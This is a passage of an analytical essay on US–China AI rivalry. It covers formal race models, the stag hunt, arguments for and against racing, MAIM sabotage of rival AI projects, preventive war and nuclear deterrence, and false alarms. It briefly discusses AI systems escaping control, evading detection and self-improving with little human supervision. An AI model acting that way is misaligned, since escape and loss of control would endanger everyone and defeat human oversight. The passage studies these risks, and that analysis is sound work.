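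The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was much easier to establish, because Sweden had its own measurements and did not need to decide whether to trust anyone's account. Two days after the explosion, monitors at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes. The staff first suspected their own plant, but other Swedish stations were measuring radiation too, and the wind direction suggested that it came from the Soviet Union. Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening, and governments soon negotiated a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents.

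Like radioactive fallout, an escaped AI could cross a border, and its victims might suspect their own equipment first. But radioactive particles show what kind of source they came from, while the origin of malicious code can stay unclear. An AI might also try to avoid detection, which radiation and anthrax do not. The contamination from Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk stayed mostly inside the Soviet Union, so Washington could be slow or mistaken without serious consequences. It took about four years to correct the mistaken belief in a missile gap and thirteen to settle the main question about Sverdlovsk, and AI developers would have replaced their models many times in either period.

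### How Washington and Beijing saw each other in 2026

In November 2026, Bessent said that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The South Korean bank break-ins gave him some evidence. But American models could look just as dangerous to Beijing after the July attacks on Hugging Face and on the open-source project in AISI's test. A longer American lead would not help prevent such incidents.

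Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said during his September visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump's attitude makes sense if he thinks losing the race is the greater danger. "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win," he said in July. But his dismissals also make American warnings less credible. If the president sees no threat to humanity, Chinese officials can easily conclude that his government's complaints about Chinese models are motivated by competition.

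Xi's statement was cheap talk in the technical sense, but it may still be true. He might sincerely fear a loss of control, and the leader of a one-party state has other reasons to want technology under control. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Even a government that was truly worried about safety would resist limits that kept it permanently in second place, so the objection does not prove that Beijing is insincere, though an American sceptic might take it that way.

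Many Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for talks out of weakness. In July, Asia Times (2026) summarised their argument that the Trump administration feared losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries on 17 July. The state newspaper Global Times wrote that American panic made sense because Chinese models now competed with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The columnist Chen Xia expected the talks to produce only "toothless" clauses. Chen thought Trump wanted a success before the November elections, as well as rules that would keep other countries behind.

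Chinese models had improved quickly, and a government that thought it was losing its lead would have reason to negotiate. But Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in May, two months before the partnerships, so the partnerships cannot explain why the subject came up. A government worried about accidents would also have asked for talks, so the request, like the German ships in 1940, fits more than one explanation.

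Americans had their own grounds for distrust. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called this groundless. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown on safety grounds. Lim and Kok quote him as saying that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. A reader in Beijing could take the essay as a plea for caution or for keeping China behind, and Amodei may well have meant both.

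Each side may also overestimate how united the other is. AsiaOne reports that Bessent played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Chinese officials who dealt mainly with Bessent's Treasury might mistake its position for settled American policy, or think a dispute between departments was a coordinated tactic.

Independent analysts worry about the distrust itself. Those interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) warned that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff". Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, American policy partly responds to a threat that it could help to create. But Jervis criticised Cold War scholars who made a similar argument, writing that they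 blamed the arms race on mutual fear while largely assuming that the Soviet Union had no aggressive aims. The dispute over AI also depends on what China's leaders want, which their public statements cannot settle.

George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem, but he expected some cooperation on common interests. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thought the two countries could set up an alert system for AI incidents without trusting each other first, if they acknowledged that both were vulnerable. In public, though, Bessent was warning about Chinese models, and Chinese commentators were writing about American panic.

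## Whether knowing more about a rival makes a race safer

If Washington and Beijing each knew exactly how advanced the other's AI was, some of their fears would probably fade. Bostrom's account of races in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* supports this. He says a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the other project does not exist. He thinks the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they had known that Germany was not close to one.

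But a government that learns its rival is only weeks behind may drop precautions it would otherwise have kept. Bostrom and two colleagues explored this possibility with a mathematical model, and later researchers changed its assumptions and reached different conclusions.

### How a laggard makes the leader less safe

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first AI. Luck gives each team a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ, with all values equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so:

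score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team equally. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the laggard accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *s* is the leader's safety. It can also overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be its chance of avoiding a disaster, which is almost *s* − *D*. The leader therefore keeps its lead only if:

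s − D ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ D ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the laggard would overtake, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.4 from overtaking and 0.3 from accepting defeat. With enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety and the risk of disaster falls to zero, although neither team's capability has changed. The laggard loses in both cases, but when enmity is higher, the leader reduces its own safety because the laggard would otherwise reduce safety to overtake it.

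States can try to reduce enmity by building trust, merging their projects or sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a pledge by AI companies to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If both teams valued those causes as highly as their own profits, a pledge of 60 percent would cut enmity from 0.5 to 0.2, enough to prevent the disaster in the example. Rival states would find such a pledge hard to trust, because no court could enforce it against a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that even a winning company might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

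### What more information does to the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everybody's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, wide range of capability (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
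| Low enmity, narrow range of capability (e = 0.2, µ = 0.5) | 0% | 72% | 35% |

A team that knows nobody's capability has an even chance of winning. If it cuts safety slightly, it takes an extra risk in every race it would have won anyway and gains only in the few that were almost tied. In both examples, the added risk outweighs the gain.

Knowing more about a rival can raise the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. When capabilities vary widely, two teams are rarely both weak, so a reckless team rarely wins. But when capabilities are public, even two strong teams will cut corners if they learn that they are close in capability.

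The second row is an exception in which public information makes the race safer. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, twice the largest possible capability, so teams that know only their own capability rely heavily on cutting corners. When capabilities are public, a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety because enmity is low.

Extra competitors make the first race much more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster is between 60 and 67 percent in all three conditions. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, although few of them could have competed with the leading laboratories.

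### Knowledge of capability and knowledge of danger

The model is not a reason to hide evidence that AI is dangerous. Its teams already know exactly how much risk each level of precaution leaves and are uncertain only about capability, so it doesn't cover a state's decision about whether to reveal a warning sign.

A small change to the model suggests how learning about danger might make a race safer. Suppose both teams in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, discover that a disaster would be worse than they thought, with a value of −1 instead of 0. The difference between winning and losing to the rival is still 0.5, but the difference between winning and a disaster is now 2. Enmity is the first difference divided by the second, so it falls to 0.25. The leader's safety rises to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 percent to 20 percent.

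Learning that a disaster is more likely might not make the teams more careful. Suppose both teams learn that every level of precaution gives only half the chance of success they had assumed. This halves the laggard's expected benefit from both overtaking and accepting defeat, so its choice stays the same. The leader therefore takes the same precautions as before, and the true chance of disaster is 80 percent.

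The teams ignore this news because waiting is not an option in the model. One of them always builds the AI, however dangerous it looks. A warning about the likelihood of disaster is more useful to states that can hold back.

### What changes when states can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. Each state passes through three levels of knowledge and can use the technology safely once it reaches the third. Before then, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Using the most powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, at the price of a higher risk of disaster.

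In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead of the other. Both states always use the most powerful version if each use carries a risk of disaster below about 17 percent. If the risk is between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits. Above about 20 percent, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both use only the weaker version.

Suppose engineers cut the risk of each use from 22 percent to 16 percent. Both states would stop waiting, and with the other values in the example unchanged, the chance that the race ends in disaster would rise from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Further cuts in the risk of each use reduce the danger, because the states are already using the most powerful version at every stage.

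If states that had believed the risk was 16 percent received convincing evidence that it was 22 percent, both would therefore have reason to wait. With enmity of 0.6, however, they would tolerate a higher risk before holding back. These figures describe the safest outcome that the states' incentives allow, and real governments may fail to reach it.

The two models give different results for close races. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller known lead always makes the leader less safe, unless the lead is still large enough to allow complete safety. In the later model, a capable laggard with a bitter rival may gamble on a technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so a tie can be safer than a gap. For a laggard that is too weak to gain much by gambling, or that cares less about losing, catching up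 raises the risk.

### When luck can decide the race

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part:

chance that a state wins = σ(m × its lead in score)

Here σ is the logistic function that CAISI uses in its capability estimates, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73 percent if it is 5, and 98 percent if it is 20.

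A state gains less by cutting corners when luck matters more. Public information then tends to make the race safer, because a state that knows it is far behind can stop taking desperate risks. If small leads are decisive, states that discover they are close to their rivals do the most damage. In an example with enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

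Emery-Xu and colleagues find four historical cases that fit their model. During the missile gap scare, the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles without proving it had them, and the United States rushed to build its own. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and it set off a race. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons from 1979 without provoking its rivals to do the same. Most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers and have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of racing.

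These cases illustrate the model but are weak tests of it. After analysts corrected their mistake about Soviet missiles in 1961, the United States still expanded its missile force from about 40 to more than 1,000 by 1965. If ignorance had been the main cause of the build-up, better information should have slowed it. Governments had other reasons to accept the treaty, including access to civilian nuclear technology.

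The same information about AI could therefore become more dangerous over time. Both governments might slow down after seeing CAISI's public estimates of China's lag if a lead of a few months is rarely decisive. But if such a lead could be decisive, as in Bostrom's example of a six-month gap, news that the gap is narrowing might lead them to cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that leads become more decisive as researchers learn what a technology requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, scientists could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and the American government had begun to put speed first.

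In the basic version of both models, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. When two states run AGI, the loser's system can also cause one. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this added risk weakens both sides' incentive to be careful, since each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities, enmity is 0.9, and both systems contribute equally to the risk, precautions can fall by 45 percent.

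All these models leave out the misperceptions that Jervis described. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that diplomacy cannot entirely remove the resulting risk of miscalculation, and accurate estimates of a rival's progress would not remove it either.

### Whether racing is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Supporters of racing often describe AI this way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) does too, but treats the result as dangerous. It measures a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure.

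The formula leads to that conclusion because it subtracts nothing for the chance of a disaster. It leaves this out on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat and misalignment a later one. A government that expected to lose control of its own system soon would have no reason to use such a formula.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with the payoffs they attribute to supporters of racing and change them in three steps. These are the payoffs for state A, and state B's mirror them:

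| Outcome | Supporters of racing | Severe risks added | Decisive advantage doubted | Benefits of cooperation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only A races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both governments come to believe that loss of control is likely, the value of a mutual race falls from 2 to 1. The value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3, partly because a state that loses control of its AI cannot use it to dominate anyone. But racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, because it is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. Even in the third column, A does better to race if it has any doubt about B's restraint. Restraint becomes better only with the last change, and only if A is confident enough that B will hold back too.

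With the final payoffs, that means a more than one-in-three chance that B will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, which mainly show the order of preference. Both sides prefer cooperation, but neither wants to be the only one holding back. Game theorists call this pattern a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

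Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, the payoff from a mutual race could fall below 0, and racing might no longer be A's best response if B races. But B could also cause a disaster by racing alone, so A's payoff of 0 for staying out would have to fall as well.

A's decision therefore depends on how much danger it adds by joining. Suppose a disaster is worth −10 and B racing alone has a 20 percent chance of causing one. If A stays out, its expected payoff is −2. If A joins and the chance of disaster becomes *p*, its expected payoff is 2 × (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 2 − 12*p*. Joining is better for A as long as *p* is below one third. Someone who thinks a second racer would push the first to cut corners will expect *p* to be high, while someone who thinks A is more careful than B and likely to win may even expect *p* to be below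 20 percent.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the second argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*. He fears that a dictatorship that won the race to superintelligence could rule permanently. He also thinks racing could help with safety, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The United States could use part of its lead for alignment work at the most dangerous stage, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

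Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports part of the case for racing. With enmity of 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, but a leader ahead by 0.5 can maintain complete safety. Slowing down while a determined rival catches up could therefore leave both sides less safe. Supporters of racing can also argue that researchers need the most advanced systems to study how they fail and to help with alignment work.

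The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different reason to accelerate in *Racing Toward Clarity* (2025), arguing that faster development of AGI could make relations between states more stable. States may be most likely to act on exaggerated fears while nobody knows what AGI can do, and a shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for such mistakes. Rendall and colleagues cite her when discussing the hope that AGI would have fewer of the biases that lead governments to misjudge each other.

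### Replies to the case for racing

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the United States gaining a lead, keeping it and then using it for safety. Racing does not widen the gap if China speeds up just as much. A lead may also be easy to steal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, while only level five would stop the best-equipped states. They also doubt that a small lead would be decisive, since the winner might need to be many generations of AI ahead.

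Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. They write that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to accept American terms or be disarmed without unacceptable harm, and not to start a preventive war first. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power inside the United States.

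If AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers also have half as long to work with each generation before the next replaces it. Better AI tools might make up for some of the lost time, but a state in a race has a strong incentive to use them to build more capable systems instead. Tests that reveal danger are also of little use to a government that will not stop development.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence could make one state dominant, that state's rivals would have a motive to attack before the system was finished. The system might also be too powerful for its owners to control, or give them enough power to undermine democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a problem of trust, like the stag hunt, and that cooperation serves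 each state's own interests. A supporter of racing can reply that a state might fear domination by its rival more than any of these dangers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, worry that officials who reasoned this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

Kreps's argument depends on what becomes clear. A race might reveal which state is more capable, and in a close and decisive contest, knowing this makes both sides less safe. It could reveal less about whether the systems are misaligned, because racing states have reasons to keep their work secret. Uncertainty might continue after AGI, since governments would then have to guess how soon somebody would reach superintelligence.

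States also have options between racing and trusting each other. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Rendall and colleagues favour sharing alignment research even without a pact, because no state benefits if its rival loses control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

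Stafford and colleagues' model gives states a reason to choose carefully what they share with rivals. Sharing a small safety improvement could persuade a cautious rival to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back, but if the rival was going to deploy the system anyway, the improvement would reduce the danger to everyone. Sharing evidence that a system is dangerous is less likely to encourage deployment, as long as the rival believes it.

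### Whether China is racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a state is racing if its decisions about frontier AI mainly serve the goal of reaching AGI before others. By this definition, a country can subsidise chip factories and want better models without racing to AGI.

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged from China's public statements and behaviour that it was not yet racing. They also saw nothing like the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that researchers still moved between countries and leading laboratories, that many of the best models were open-weight, and that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI.

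Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, looked at official statements and evidence about investment and concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China.

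This evidence shows what China does openly, but it is weaker at ruling out a secret project. A company that is behind may publish its model's parameters to win customers while the state works on something else, even though publishing them would be an odd choice for a government trying to hide its progress. Some of the evidence is more than a year old, and Chinese models have improved quickly since. If Beijing restricted foreign access to its most advanced models, as it has reportedly considered doing, one of the signs against a race would weaken.

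China could also start racing because it believed the United States already was. An American official who feels certain that China is racing will see little point in holding back, and a Chinese official may then treat the American acceleration as proof that restraint is hopeless. In the stag hunt, both would be choosing sensibly given their beliefs, even if neither country had initially wanted a race.

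## Sabotage and preventive attack against a rival's AI project

A state may consider using force if it believes that its rival is racing and that neither warnings nor offers will stop it. It might fear that the rival will keep control of a very powerful AI and use it to dominate other states, or that the rival will lose control of the AI and endanger everybody. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, treats both outcomes as threats to other states' survival and proposes sabotage as the response, under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

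A state's alternatives to an attack depend on whether it fears that its rival will lose control of the AI or use it to gain dominance. A government that is about to lose control of its system has the same interest as the state warning it, so good evidence might persuade it to stop or accept help. Such evidence will not persuade a government that wants dominance and expects to get it. An attack can also come too late to stop an AI that has escaped, because destroying a data centre achieves little if copies are running elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues think people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent.

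### How MAIM is supposed to work

MAIM assumes that sole possession of superintelligence would let a state overwhelm its rivals, and that no great power would wait for this to happen. The expected route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. People would supervise little of this work, so a recursion could also lead to loss of control. MAIM also assumes that rivals can disrupt such a project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they can, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to put underground and chips from a fragile supply chain, and the companies developing it often have lax security.

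A worried state would respond in stages, starting with spying and moving to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and finally wider hostilities. The rival could back down at any stage. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat can work even if the target could never prove who sabotaged its project.

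Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect states to have a motive for sabotage whether or not anyone adopts the proposal, and they think it would make the resulting conflict more orderly. Under the proposal, states would discuss in advance what they would not tolerate, start with limited measures, and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals became alarmed. A state that expected sabotage would gain less by rushing, and both sides would have a reason to accept inspections.

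Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three conditions, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He puts the chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at about 70 percent. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down:

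0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

The same estimates imply a chance of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent, that China does serious damage and the United States does not back down. That risk makes the 25 percent figure less encouraging. All of these estimates are one analyst's guesses, and adding ten percentage points to each would raise the 25 percent to 39 percent.

### Whether a state could define the trigger

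MIRI argues that a recursion may not be a clear trigger for an attack, because states could approach it gradually. AI systems already help with AI research, and their share of the work can grow without any single step that would justify an attack. A model that programs better will probably also be better at AI research, even if its developers wanted it for something else. Developers can then extend its abilities after training in ways they did not foresee. If full automation led to superintelligence within days or weeks, a rival might have no time to respond.

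Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections, this last stage takes months to years. They also argue that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while foreign analysts may not be able to tell how much of a laboratory's research its AI is doing. This is part of the observability problem that AI Frontiers raised.

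MIRI also considers the plan circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor this limit more easily, but it would also block harmless projects and delay the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier limits if inspections and the threat of sabotage support them.

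### Whether sabotage buys much time

MIRI expects most sabotage to only delay a project, because developers can restart from a saved version of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is also spread across sites with different equipment and operators. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, took part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but he never saw sabotage halt development. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

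Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay could last longer, because powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They also say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous methods if those attracted less sabotage.

However, better protection could make the threat more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. States would then have lost the limited measures they were supposed to try first.

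A six-month delay to the leading project might let a rival state that is four to nine months behind catch up. That gives the rival a motive to sabotage even a safe project, and the target will know this when the rival talks about danger. A delay reduces the risk of misalignment only if the developers use it to make the system safer. Race models suggest that a leader whose advantage has shrunk may cut precautions instead.

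### Whether the target would see an act of war

Three RAND researchers, including Mazarr, called the threat to sabotage a rival's AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage to prevent it is self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view as they learn what superintelligence could do, just as governments came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

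This may be a good moral argument, but a government whose data centres are under attack may not accept it and may sincerely deny seeking dominance. The centres may also serve its banks, hospitals and armed forces, so an attack on its AI project could look like the start of a wider war. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would have to watch the other closely for a moment of danger that neither could reliably identify.

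In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND considers how a state might deter attacks on its AI project. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI in return may achieve little if the attacker is losing the race, since it would be giving up a less valuable AI than the one it damaged. A threat to answer a small or ambiguous attack with nuclear weapons is hard to believe. An attacker that expects to stay hidden may not fear retaliation, though an attack small enough to hide may also do less damage. Mueller adds that China may not want to attack, because it could let American companies lead and then copy and apply their work.

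Hendrycks and Khoja's reply in September 2025 left the main parts of MAIM in place. Researchers at RAND have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr suggests that the two countries gather better intelligence, keep up with each other's progress, make their societies and AI facilities more resilient, and formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, and its aim is neither to win the race nor to slow it.

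Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers complete dominance. MAIM's supporters think recursive self-improvement could open a large gap between rivals within months. Mazarr also thinks well-protected data centres would calm both sides, because neither could hope to destroy the other's, but Hendrycks and Khoja think heavy protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Mueller accepts that a state cannot both protect its AI from attack as fully as possible and leave it exposed to reassure a rival.

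### Preventive war as a commitment problem

Better information would reduce some of these dangers but not remove the motive for preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. In his 1995 theory of war, James Fearon treats preventive war as a commitment problem. The rising state would like to promise restraint, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is strong.

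In the earlier example of two states dividing $100, each can expect $30 from a war, after subtracting the $20 it would cost them. Suppose state A is about to finish an AI that will raise its chance of winning from 50 percent to 90 percent. If A promises to leave B $40 after that and keeps its promise, both states will do better than by fighting now, since A will keep $60. But once A has its AI, B's expected result from war will be 10 percent of $100 minus $20, or a loss of $10. A could then demand the whole $100, and giving in would be B's best choice. If B expects A to do this, it will prefer to fight now for an expected $30.

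Neither state in the example has misjudged anything. A may be sincere, but its next government could want more. A could solve the problem by giving B something now that B could keep, such as access to the same AI, but A would then lose its advantage.

Delaney considers another solution, in which the United States would give its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments. The AI would also have to block attempts to create a successor without the rule. China would need proof that the rule worked and that every other system had it too, and the United States might not want to accept such a strict limit on itself. China could also hope that a dominant United States would hold back, especially if some Chinese nuclear weapons had survived, but it could not rely on this.

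When a state fears that a rival will lose control of its AI, evidence of the rival government's good intentions is not enough. That government may fully intend to keep its promise and still be unable to make its AI comply. The state should therefore ask for evidence about the AI system as well.

The leading state may also be tempted to attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI as well as to deny them to rivals. Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might attack to preserve its lead.

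Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war over AI will happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they may not be able to eliminate a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible intelligence explosion could make a government willing to run a similar risk. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, might turn into war more easily if both sides also feared losing the AI race.

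### Whether AI could undermine nuclear retaliation

Preventive war is most tempting if a rival's AI could take away a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Some analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, disable the systems that control them, or make missile defence nearly perfect. A state with such an AI could destroy most of its rival's weapons and stop the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja list this as one way superintelligence could bring total dominance.

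Fearon disagrees in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a much weaker state can be too dangerous to invade. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AI could make a rival far richer and its army far better without making a weaker nuclear state safe to invade.

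To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy or stop almost every weapon on the first attempt, without having realistically tested the attack. If it had to destroy 100 weapons and had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, it would destroy them all only about 37 percent of the time. Even with a 99.9 percent chance per weapon, at least one would survive about 10 percent of the time.

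The defender could also make the attacker's task harder by using more decoys, moving its weapons at random and disconnecting its control systems from outside networks. If the attacker's missile defences improved, the defender could deliver weapons by other means. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon argues that AI cannot predict a random choice if it lacks the necessary information, and that an attacker could not reliably estimate its chance of success.

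The calculation above would be too reassuring if one attack could disable many weapons at once, for example through a shared control system. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be only temporary, and that states can isolate their systems more thoroughly. He concedes that states would have no obvious defence against an AI that could manipulate their leaders or officers at will.

Fearon also doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence beyond human understanding. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. They cite a comparison with gorillas, which could hardly have foreseen how humans would defeat them. Their objection is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives governments no way to tell which imagined weapons deserve a response. Fearon at least identifies obstacles that a very intelligent planner would still face.

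If Fearon is right, a state with secure nuclear forces has less to fear from a rival that reaches AGI first, and less reason to attack it. But leaders may panic before countermeasures are ready. Fearon thinks that improved first-strike capabilities could be dangerous in an intense crisis, when each side fears that the other will strike first. His argument deals mainly with domination by another state, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security. An escaped AI would have no cities that a state could threaten in retaliation.

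### False alarms and missed dangers

A state can attack a rival's AI project because of a false alarm, or do nothing while a real danger grows. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) draws on CNN's reporting to describe how one false alarm began in spring 2026. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. A report about an escaped AI could be wrong in the same way, and could be harder to check because there would be no ship to search.

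A government can reduce false alarms by demanding more evidence, but it will then miss more real dangers. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and a warning sign appears in 60 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. Now suppose a rival has two independent sources, each detecting such a sign at these rates, and must choose when to attack.

| Rule for attacking | Attacks on dangerous systems | Attacks on safe systems | Dangerous systems missed |
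|---|---|---|---|
| Either source reports a sign | 84 | 324 | 16 |
| One chosen source reports a sign | 60 | 180 | 40 |
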